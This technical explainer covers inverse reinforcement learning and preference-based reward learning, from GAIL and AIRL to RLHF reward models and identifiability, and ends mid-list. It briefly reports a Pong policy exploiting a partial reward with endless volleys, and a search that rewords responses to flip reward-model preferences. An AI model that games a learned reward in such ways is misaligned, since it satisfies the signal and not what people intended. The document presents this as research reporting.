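For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_expert). The commuter chose the toll road on 80% of mornings. If the policy starts at 50%, D is 0.5/1.3, or 0.38, for the toll road and 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, for the free road. The rewards are 0.96 and 0.34, so the policy shifts towards the toll road. Once it reaches 80%, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for both roads.

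At that point, the signal contains no information about minutes or dollars. If roadworks lengthen the toll-road trip by ten minutes, the finished discriminator still rates the roads equally, so a policy retrained on it would not learn to prefer either. An older copy of the discriminator wouldn't help. It would give the toll road a higher reward, but only because the policy at the time was taking that road too rarely. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) rule out GAIL's discriminator as a reward for this reason in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

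GAIL imitated experts well. Ho and Ermon compared it with behavioural cloning and two feature-matching methods on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one simple reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as many trial runs as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward.

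### Separating the reward from the route

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps the contest between classifier and policy but builds the discriminator so that a reward survives at the end. D is now the probability that a step came from the expert:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(u | s))

The algorithm can compute π(u | s), the action probability under its own policy, so it only has to learn f. When the policy matches the expert and D settles at 0.5, exp(f) must equal π(u | s), so f becomes log π(u | s) rather than a constant. For the commuter who takes the toll road 80% of the time, f is −0.22 for the toll road and −1.61 for the free road. The policy is trained on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(u | s), where −log π(u | s) is the usual entropy bonus.

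This f is a valid reward in the environment where AIRL learned it, but it transfers poorly to other environments. By the soft Bellman equations, log π(u | s) = Q(s, u) − V(s), which is called the advantage, and Q depends on where each action leads. Suppose an expert always reaches a door by going left around a wall. The advantage rewards turning left, and it still does so if the gap in the wall moves to the right, even though the expert only wanted to reach the door.

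AIRL therefore splits f into two learned networks, g and h:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Adding a term of the form γh(s′) − h(s) to a reward, which researchers call shaping, doesn't change which policy is best, so demonstrations alone cannot reveal whether a learned reward contains one. With h there to absorb it, g can hold the reward itself. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the value function V plus a constant, if training reaches its optimum and

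- the expert follows the softmax policy of maximum causal entropy,
- the true reward depends only on the state,
- each action in each state always leads to the same next state, and
- the environment is "decomposable", meaning that its transitions connect the states in enough ways to tell g and h apart.

The last condition can fail on a grid coloured like a chessboard. If every move leads to a square of the other colour, every policy spends the same time on black squares. A bonus for black squares then has no effect on behaviour and can't be inferred from it, though it would matter if the agent could stand still. Allowing the agent to stay put in each state removes the ambiguity.

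These conditions are demanding. For example, a true reward that penalizes motor effort violates the second, because effort depends on the action. Fu and colleagues also prove that a learned reward must be a function of the state alone if it is to yield the right policy under every possible set of transitions.

In their experiments, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and far better when it changed. One test used the simulated ant with two disabled legs.

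### Learning Q and reading off the reward

Training two networks against each other is often unstable, and small implementation details can decide whether it works. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest by learning one soft Q-function, which determines both a policy (through the softmax rule) and a reward. The reward follows from Q in one step, as in Bajgar and colleagues' Bayesian method, except that the soft value V replaces the ordinary maximum:

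R(s, u) = Q(s, u) − γ × (the average of V(s′) over the states s′ that may come next)

IQ-Learn looks for the Q-function that maximises

E_expert[φ(R(s, u))] − (1 − γ) × (the average of V(s₀) over starting states s₀)

where R is the reward above. The first term raises the reward of the expert's steps. The second holds down the value of the starting states, which counts every available option, so Q can't simply rise everywhere. One choice for φ is φ(x) = x − αx², which discourages very large rewards.

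The commuter's problem ends after one step, so we can set γ = 0. Without the penalty (α = 0), the objective is 0.8Q(toll) + 0.2Q(free) − V(home), which is the average log probability of the commuter's choices under the softmax rule. It is highest when Q(toll) exceeds Q(free) by 1.386, as in maximum entropy IRL.

In general, the objective is concave in Q, so it has a single peak, at least when Q is not limited to functions that a particular network can represent. Programmers can add the method to existing soft Q-learning code in fewer than 15 lines. On Atari games, Garg and colleagues report scores three to seven times those of earlier imitation methods, with a third as much practice. The rewards they recovered correlated strongly with the true ones. But these rewards depend on the action as well as the state, so AIRL's proof of portability does not cover them.

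### Two hundred million road segments

Another drawback of a Q-function for route planning is that it depends on the destination. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) models the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states. A table of rewards needs one entry for each state and action, whereas a table of Q-values for every destination would need about 200 million times as many. The rewards also need to be computed only once, after which a fast graph search can find the best route for each request.

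Road navigation is also easier than robotics in one respect, because the transitions are known and deterministic. Google's developers could therefore keep the classical algorithms and concentrate on reducing the computation they need.

They collected two weeks of trips from people using the app's navigation mode, removed names and poor recordings, and split the trips by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for validation. The average drive lasted 13 minutes and covered about 100 road segments. They divided the map into regions and trained a separate model for each, which took 1.4 years of GPU time in total.

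The developers tried three kinds of reward. The first was a linear model with 3,900 parameters worldwide, and the second was a small neural network with 144,000. The third, and largest, gave each of the 360 million links in the road graph its own adjustable reward, with a penalty that kept most of these rewards at zero. The final system added the neural network's output to these separate rewards.

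Its planner, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, first uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to compute the best total reward from every segment to the destination. Starting from those values, it then applies the soft Bellman equation H times. The resulting policy makes softmax choices for H steps and follows the single best route after that. With H = 0 this is a maximum margin method, with H = 1 it is Bayesian IRL, and with unlimited H it is maximum entropy IRL. Accuracy was highest at H = 10, where training was also 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. The developers suggest that people may choose routes this way, weighing all the options nearby and only roughly estimating the rest of the trip.

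A prediction counted as accurate only if the best route under the learned reward matched the traveller's whole route. The two hand-made baselines were the fastest route and the fastest route with manually tuned penalties for such things as U-turns and unpaved roads. The table gives the accuracy of the learned rewards for driving in nine test cities, where the baselines scored 40.3% and 42.7%.

| Method | Linear | Neural network | One reward per link | Network plus links |
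|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

The headline gains of 16% and 24% are relative improvements over the baseline with penalties. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for driving worldwide, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the nine cities. A looser measure, the overlap between the predicted and actual routes, improved much less for driving worldwide, from 0.69 to 0.72.

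Most of the gain came from using a larger reward model, and little came from the new planner. Replacing the linear reward with the largest model adds almost five percentage points in the bottom row of the table, while the receding horizon beats the next-best method by only 0.2, which could be due to chance.

Some of the 360 million parameters correct errors in the map rather than capture travellers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate never closes and travellers drove through it. The model gave that link a large positive adjustment to cancel the error. The adjustment improves directions, but it isn't evidence that travellers prefer roads with gates. The separate rewards also provide no information about roads that haven't opened yet, so for a new road this part of the model is no better than behavioural cloning.

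Several of the developers' ideas failed:

- They tried a standard eigenvector solver for the backward pass, but away from the destination the numbers became too small for it to compute accurately.
- They tried solving the forward pass directly instead of step by step. This was faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes and no better beyond that.
- They considered having the model choose among the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests. The traveller's actual route was often not one of them.
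- They considered training in one region and using the result everywhere, but accuracy dropped when they tested regional models outside their own regions.

Maximum entropy training broke down when rewards came close to zero, because driving in circles then carried almost no penalty. The number of circular routes grows faster with length than their unnormalized probabilities shrink, so the normalizing constant Z becomes infinite. A finite horizon H prevents this by limiting the length of routes.

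### Rewards from video

Much of the 2026 work on robots has moved from inferring the reward that explains a demonstration to directly estimating how much of a task is done. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes visual progress models, which make this estimate from camera images. The estimate can serve as a reward even when the robot finishes the task in a way that no demonstrator used.

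Many of these systems build on vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together, so one model can judge many tasks from written instructions. They still need examples of progress, and the easiest way to label a video frame is with the fraction of the video that has passed. This works for a flawless demonstration, but if the robot drops a bottle halfway through, the label keeps rising even though the robot has lost progress. Some developers play videos in reverse to teach a model what losing progress looks like, but a dropped bottle doesn't look like a grasp played backwards. Wang and colleagues instead recorded almost 16 hours of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles, and marked the frames in which something went wrong. They trained a model on targets that fall during those frames, and it tracked progress on the parcel task more accurately than SARM, an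 earlier progress model.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLORA, a system that learns a reward from five demonstrations. FLORA first tracks points on the gripper and the objects in three dimensions, which removes most of the effect of colour, lighting and camera angle. A language model then writes a short program that turns these movements into a progress score, and an optimiser tunes the program's numbers. FLORA adds changes in this score to a plain success signal as a shaping term, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. On the real robot, the success signal comes from a classifier, whose errors could still change which policy is best.

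Xu and colleagues used FLORA's reward to train a real robot arm. After 20 minutes of training, the arm opened a box in 20 of 20 attempts and inserted a peg in 20 of 20. With ReWiND, a reward model trained on these tasks and a large collection of robot videos, the arm opened the box 8 times and inserted the peg 5 times after the same amount of training. With the success signal alone, it scored 0 on both. ReWiND matched FLORA on both tasks by 40 minutes. After an hour of training to unscrew a light bulb, the arm succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts with FLORA and in none with the other two. The researchers also reused the box-opening reward on two unfamiliar boxes. After half an hour of training, the arm opened them in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts with FLORA and in none with ReWiND.

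In another test, a neural network trained on the same five demonstrations replaced FLORA's program. The network's score correlated slightly better than the program's with elapsed time in successful runs (0.99 against 0.97), but worse with the true ranking of successful, partly successful and random runs (0.60 against 0.80). This suggests that checking whether a reward rises steadily through a successful video is a weak test of its quality.

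*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a much larger comparison. It tested 27 evaluators, including general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,117 videos of real robots that sometimes failed. The best were good at judging finished attempts. They gave the most complete attempt at a task the highest final score at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

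None of the models reliably detected lost progress partway through. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given a video's frames in order, it detected 24% of the drops in progress, and 74% of the drops it reported were real. When it was given only two frames at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of the drops it reported were real. The hardest errors to detect were objects put neatly in the wrong place, which look like progress unless the model checks the instruction. An evaluator can therefore be good enough to select which recordings to train on and still give poor step-by-step rewards.

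Liang and colleagues also tested camera views that didn't show the task at all. None of the 27 evaluators had a way to report insufficient evidence, and most of those that compared two frames at a time still reported progress.

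## Inferring a reward from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can perform the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a simulated one-legged robot, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. In learning from comparisons, people pick the outcome they prefer from each pair, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that makes their choices likely.

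### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons. If outcomes A and B have rewards R(A) and R(B), a person prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

The last expression is the logistic function of the reward difference. The formula is the softmax rule with two options and σ = 1. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins.

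To fit the reward, the algorithm minimises the average of this loss over all the answers:

loss = −log P(preferred outcome over rejected outcome)

Suppose the current learned reward is −6 for the commuter's toll road and −7 for the free road, which gives the toll road a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the commuter prefers the toll road and 1.31 if they prefer the free road. Gradient descent with step size α changes the gap between the two rewards by α times the predicted probability of the road the commuter did not prefer. A preference for the toll road therefore widens the gap by 0.27α, and a preference for the free road narrows it by 0.73α. These changes cancel out on average when the commuter prefers the toll road 73% of the time, as predicted.

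### Demonstrations as choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons and demonstrations as the same kind of evidence, a noisy choice from a set of options. The set is the two options shown to the person in a comparison, or all the paths the person could have taken in a demonstration. For demonstrations, the softmax rule becomes the formula for the probability of a path in maximum entropy IRL.

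Other behaviour also counts as a comparison once the analyst works out what the options were. Someone who switches off a robot, for example, evidently preferred the robot stopping where it was to the robot carrying on.

If the choices are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply:

P(all the choices) = Π [ exp(R(cᵢ)/σᵢ) / Σ exp(R(c)/σᵢ) ]

Here cᵢ is the option the person chose on occasion i, the sum runs over the options available on that occasion, and σᵢ is the noise scale for that kind of evidence.

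This helps with the commuter who seemed to like tolls. The record of 100 mornings fixed 15a − 4b at 1.386 but left a and b undetermined. Suppose an app asks which road the commuter would take if the toll were $8, and the commuter picks the free road in 60% of the answers. The log odds of the toll road are then 15a − 8b = −0.405. The two equations give a = 0.21 and b = 0.45, so the commuter dislikes tolls and values a minute at 47 cents.

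That calculation uses σ = 1 for both sources. If answers to hypothetical questions are twice as noisy as choices on real mornings, the estimated value of a minute from the same data is 43 cents.

A system can also use the shared formula to decide which kind of evidence to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning it. A demonstration indicates that the person prefers one behavior to many alternatives, but the analyst has to guess what those alternatives were, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

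### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made comparisons practical for large neural networks. Their system ran three processes at once:

- A policy acted in the environment and trained on the current learned reward.
- The system cut recordings of the policy into clips of one to two seconds and sent pairs of clips to a person.
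- A reward network trained on all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's reward summed over its steps.

The researchers' one change to the formula was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. When one clip's reward is 5 points higher, the original formula gives it a 99.3% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 5.0 if the person chooses the other clip. Allowing for random answers lowers the chance to 94.4% and the loss to 2.9, so a single mistaken answer distorts the learned reward less.

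On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward using 700 human answers. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. The system matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

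Christiano and colleagues found that collecting all the comparisons at the start of training produced a reward that captured only part of the task. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up extremely long volleys.

### From video clips to text

Researchers soon applied the method to language models. A reward model for text usually starts as a trained language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a complete response.

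In early work, paid labelers and researchers often disagreed about which text was better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project in which people chose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the labelers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore gave their labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

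*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) moved from summaries to general requests. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but these are closely related. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs as if they were separate data, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once.

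At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core dataset of 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The researchers later added about 76,000 more. They didn't select crowdworkers for agreement, and they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

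### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Datasets are now hundreds of times larger because language models do much of the judging. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People supervised data quality, and language models working from human guidance extended the curation to the rest. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these data beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks.

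Some developers skip the separate reward model and ask a general-purpose language model to judge. They can then improve the judge's instructions instead of its weights. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses 500 benchmark cases to develop written evaluation guidance, which it calls "skills," and tests judges on 1,263 others.

Those cases come from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the widely used RewardBench. It contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six categories, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth category has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good reward model scores every right answer to these questions above every wrong one, without strongly favouring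 one right answer over another, such as red over green.

Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. A Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic responses but only 66.3% at checking whether responses followed precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u."

The highest-scoring reward model isn't always the best choice for training a policy. Malik and colleagues found that results can fall sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

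### Many raters, one reward

Disagreement among labelers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If labelers answer independently and agree on 72.6% of pairs, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single labeler's answer only 73% to 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper one if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model reached 72.4%, so the possible improvement could have been anywhere from almost zero to 11 points.

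Agreement doesn't make the labels right, either. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who weren't expected to check facts, often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Training labelers to agree with researchers makes the data more consistent, but it also makes the learned reward closer to the researchers' preferences.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) points out that most methods also treat the answers as if they all came from one person. Suppose that for 60% of a city's commuters the toll road is worth 3 points more than the free road, and for the other 40% it is worth 3 points less. Each group picks the road it prefers 95% of the time. In the pooled answers the toll road wins 59% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model implies a gap of only 0.37 points. A gap that small would mean commuters hardly care which road they take, when in fact they all have a strong preference. An app that maximised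 this reward would send everyone down the toll road, including the 40% who strongly prefer the free road.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model can predict the preferences of people it wasn't trained on. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group. But all the labelers had passed the same screening test, so the small drop is little evidence of how well the model would predict the wider public's preferences.

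### When the noise model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that errors become rarer along a logistic curve as the reward gap grows. Anthropic's researchers tested this on comparisons they had held back from training. Their helpfulness model followed the curve closely, and a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. However, the researchers had already discarded the comparisons in which crowdworkers expressed only the weakest preference, so the test doesn't cover the closest comparisons. It also used pooled answers, which can fit the curve even if no individual's answers do.

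When people compare clips of behaviour, they may not be comparing summed reward. One clip might show the commuter driving towards work for two minutes, and another might show the commuter driving away from it for two minutes. Each clip has a summed reward of −0.4 because of the lost time, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each one equally often. But most people would surely choose the first clip, because the driver in the second is making a mistake.

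*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) contrasts the summed-reward model with one based on regret, in which people prefer the clip whose actions are closer to the best available. If people judge by regret and the analyst assumes summed reward, the learned reward will favour driving towards the office for its own sake, and will be wrong when the commuter changes jobs.

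The researchers tried teaching people to answer according to the formula instead of changing it. This has limits, since rewards learned from people taught to judge by summed reward still performed comparatively poorly.

When raters judge by regret, their preferences also depend on what they think the agent can do. A wide turn looks like a mistake unless the rater knows that the vehicle can't turn more tightly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends telling raters about such limitations or showing them typical recordings of the agent. A selection that made the agent look better than it is would shift the raters' preferences too.

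### The same answer in other words

A reward model should score a response about the same however it is worded. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering RewardBench questions in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. In the original maths questions, correct and incorrect answers always appeared in different formats. Swapping the formats cut one leading model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

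The researchers also trained their own standard reward model. Ordinary paraphrasing by a language model lowered the reward model's accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question.

Their repair adds a penalty for scoring a response y and its paraphrase y′ differently. If s is the human score for y, the new loss is

(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))²

where α, which they set to 10, controls how much consistency counts. The table compares the standard and repaired models. The last two columns give accuracy averaged over all the alterations, most of which the repaired model had never seen in training.

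| Type of question | Points lost to paraphrase, standard | Points lost, repaired | Accuracy on altered questions, standard | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 1.4 | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 6.6 | 6.4 | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 11.8 | 3.9 | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 5.5 | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The repair reduced the damage from paraphrasing on ordinary chat and safety questions but hardly changed it elsewhere. It also lowered accuracy on the unaltered questions by 2 to 6 points. On safety, the repaired model was more consistent but less accurate, even on the altered questions. Still, when Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge preferred the repaired model's picks in up to 59% of cases.

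Deliberately chosen paraphrases do far more damage, which matters because a policy in training also searches for high scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that finds the words that most influence the scores and has GPT-4o reword them, stopping when the preference flips or after 15 rounds. The search started only from pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, it flipped 38% to 53% of these pairs for three ordinary reward models, including 41% for the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, the models initially ranked fewer than a third of the pairs correctly, and the search flipped 60% to 64% of those.

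The proposed repair leaves the reward model as it is and adds a correction to its score. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The correction is a weighted sum of these features, with weights trained to restore the flipped preferences and keep other scores unchanged.

For the leading Skywork model, this restored 21% of the preferences that paraphrasing had flipped on the harmlessness data and 52% of those on TruthfulQA. It also reversed 6% of the harmlessness pairs that the model had ranked correctly in their original wording.

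The same features can help detect a paraphrase that has flipped a preference, but a detector may partly learn the style of the model that wrote its training paraphrases. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's paraphrases was 94.6% accurate on new paraphrases by GPT-4o and 72.5% accurate on Claude's.

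## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

The commuter's 100 mornings fit a reward that penalizes tolls and also one that gives a small bonus for them. Recording more mornings would not have helped, because many rewards fit even the commuter's exact probability of taking each road. Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that unlimited data still leave several rewards possible.

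### What choice probabilities reveal

Hotz and Miller's shortcut relied on the fact that, under the softmax rule with σ = 1, log odds equal differences in Q-values:

log [π(u | s) / π(u′ | s)] = Q(s, u) − Q(s, u′)

An observer can estimate the left-hand side from behaviour. Choices therefore determine the difference between any two Q-values in the same state, but not their absolute level, and they can't be used to directly compare Q-values in different states.

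In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count how many rewards behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The k action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n rewards undetermined, one for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, perfect knowledge of the policy gives 80 equations for 100 unknowns.

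They also prove that the missing numbers are the state values. An analyst can pick any values V at all, and exactly one reward will produce both those values and the observed policy:

R(s, u) = log π(u | s) + V(s) − γ × (the average of V(s′) over the states s′ that may come next)

This is the soft Bellman equation rearranged. An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less about its reward, since its choices show which action is best but not by how much. A reward of 1 for the action it takes and 0 for every other action always fits its behaviour.

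### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the transformation behind this ambiguity in 1999. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R_h(s, u) = R(s, u) + γ × (the average of h(s′)) − h(s)

The agent receives a discounted bonus for reaching a state and loses it on leaving. If we put R_h into the soft Bellman equations, the terms in h(s′) cancel and the solution is Q_h(s, u) = Q(s, u) − h(s), with V_h(s) = V(s) − h(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same and the policy does not change.

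Only shaped versions of R produce the same policy as R. If R and R′ both produce the policy π, then Q − V and Q′ − V′ are equal, because both are log π. Setting h = V − V′ and subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives R′ = R + γ × (the average of h(s′)) − h(s), which is a shaped version of R.

Setting V to zero everywhere in Cao and colleagues' formula gives a nearly trivial member of this family, R(s, u) = log π(u | s), which is also what f converges to in adversarial IRL. The estimated reward for an action is then the logarithm of how often the person takes it in that state. This estimate fits any behaviour perfectly, and anyone can compute it without considering what the actions lead to.

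In a second small problem, a commuter leaving home can turn left, onto a street with a bakery, or right, onto a street without one. The bakery street has a reward of 2, while the other street and both turns have a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, Q is 1.8 for turning left and 0 for turning right, so the commuter turns left on 86% of mornings.

| | True reward | Log of the action probability |
|---|---|---|
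| Turn left | 0 | −0.15 |
| Turn right | 0 | −1.95 |
| Drive down the bakery street | 2 | 0 |
| Drive down the other street | 0 | 0 |

Both columns predict 86%. But the right-hand column has moved the value of the bakery onto the left turn.

### Harmless at home, harmful elsewhere

The mistake does no damage as long as the streets stay as they are. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between any two policies does not change. Always turning left beats always turning right by 1.8 under either column. Their result also covers some changes to the available options, such as a platform removing one, provided the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same.

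Now suppose the city reverses its one-way system, so that the right turn leads to the bakery. The true reward predicts that the commuter will turn right on 86% of mornings, but the log-probability reward still predicts a left turn on 86% of them.

This may seem to contradict Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that shaping preserves the best policy in every MDP. Their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it would follow the bakery to the other side of town. A reward estimated from behaviour in one environment has the old destinations averaged into it. Nothing in the number −0.15 shows how much of it belongs to the turn and how much to the street beyond. (Adversarial IRL tries to separate the two by learning h as a network of its own.)

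### The commuter at a higher toll

The commuter with the toll road makes a single choice each morning, so shaping can only add the same constant to both roads' rewards. The record fixes the gap between those rewards at 15a − 4b = 1.386, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from minutes and how much from dollars.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two causes of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is superficial, because the competing rewards lead to the same behaviour everywhere. The constant added to both roads is an example. Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has not seen the agent in the right environments, and it is the kind that leads to wrong predictions.

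The first two rows below both fit the record at a $4 toll.

| Weights | Value of a minute | Toll-road share at $4 | At $8 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.20, b = 0.403 | $0.50 | 80% | 44% | 26% |
| a = 0.10, b = 0.028 | $3.57 | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| a = 0.185, b = 0.347 | $0.53 | 80% | 50% | 33% |

With a $10 toll, a road operator would lose most of this commuter's trips under the first set of weights and almost none under the second. Bayesian inference can't use these data to distinguish between the two sets, because every pair of weights with 15a − 4b = 1.386 has the same likelihood. Along that line, the posterior has the same shape as the prior.

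Behaviour at an $8 toll can separate a from b, as the app's question about that toll did earlier. Suppose the operator charges $8 for a while and the commuter takes the toll road on half of the mornings. Then 15a − 8b = 0. Together with the first equation, this gives the weights in the last row, which predict that the commuter would take the toll road on 33% of mornings at a $10 toll.

That calculation assumes that a and b stayed the same when the toll changed, and that the commuter minds the tenth dollar exactly as much as the first. Data from two tolls can't test the second assumption, because two weights can be chosen to fit two shares whether or not it is true.

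### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward they take as known. That supplies n extra facts for the n missing numbers. If u₀ is the anchor, the soft Bellman equations give

V(s) = R(s, u₀) − log π(u₀ | s) + γ × (the average of V(s′) after taking u₀)

Everything here except V is known, so the analyst can solve for V and then recover the other rewards from Cao and colleagues' formula.

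Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers set the reward for quitting to zero, with no rewards afterwards. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to later ones. They concluded that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and giving the weaker ones away.

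Zero is a plausible reward for quitting a story. Other anchors are less plausible, and Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong one can give wrong rewards and wrong predictions even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. On the bakery street, for example, the commuter can only drive on. An analyst who sets the reward for that to zero, along with the rewards for the other street and the right turn, will conclude that turning left gives the commuter a reward of 1.8 points, and will make wrong predictions once the one-way system changes.

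Van der Laan and colleagues relax the requirement to knowing only the average reward in each state under some reference policy. An analyst might estimate these averages from a separate dataset that does record rewards.

### Watching the same agent somewhere else

An analyst who can't justify an anchor may be able to observe the agent in a second environment instead. In the bakery problem, let d be the reward for turning left minus the reward for turning right, and let v be the value of the bakery street minus that of the other street. Before the city reverses the one-way system, the log odds of a left turn are d + 0.9v = 1.8. Afterwards they are d − 0.9v = −1.8. Solving the two equations gives d = 0 and v = 2, so the commuter prefers the bakery street and is indifferent between turning left and turning right.

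Cao and colleagues prove in general that if two agents share a reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. "Sufficiently different" means that no shaping term, other than a constant, can look the same in both environments. With n states and k actions, this condition gives nk equations for 2n unknown state values, so it usually holds when actions have varied effects.

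In practice, a small difference between environments is nearly as bad as no difference. With 100 mornings at $4 and 100 at $8, the standard error of b is about 0.08, which is tolerable for an estimate of 0.347. If the operator had raised the toll only to $4.40, the standard error would be about 0.87, and the analyst could not tell whether the commuter dislikes tolls. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of linear algebra, where a nearly singular system of equations magnifies errors in the estimated policy.

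A deadline can substitute for a second environment in identifying the reward. Only a final reward follows the last step before the deadline, so if that final reward is known, the agent's choices on that step show the immediate rewards. Earlier choices then show what the agent expects from the future. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies the reward up to a constant, including that the agent can reach every state and that its possible routes are varied enough. The reward must also stay the same throughout. If it can change over time, the agent's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for every state at every time step, instead of one for every state.

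### Choosing what to observe

Some second environments are far more useful than others. The analyst would learn almost nothing from a $40 toll, because the commuter would take the free road every day. The best toll differs a good deal from $4 but still leaves the commuter in some doubt about which road to take. To find it, the analyst already needs a rough idea of a and b.

Active IRL automates this kind of choice. Older versions choose the states from which to request demonstrations, and the method of Villin and colleagues chooses the environment. It assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and it has two phases:

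1. Ask the expert for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until the estimate of the reward is roughly right.
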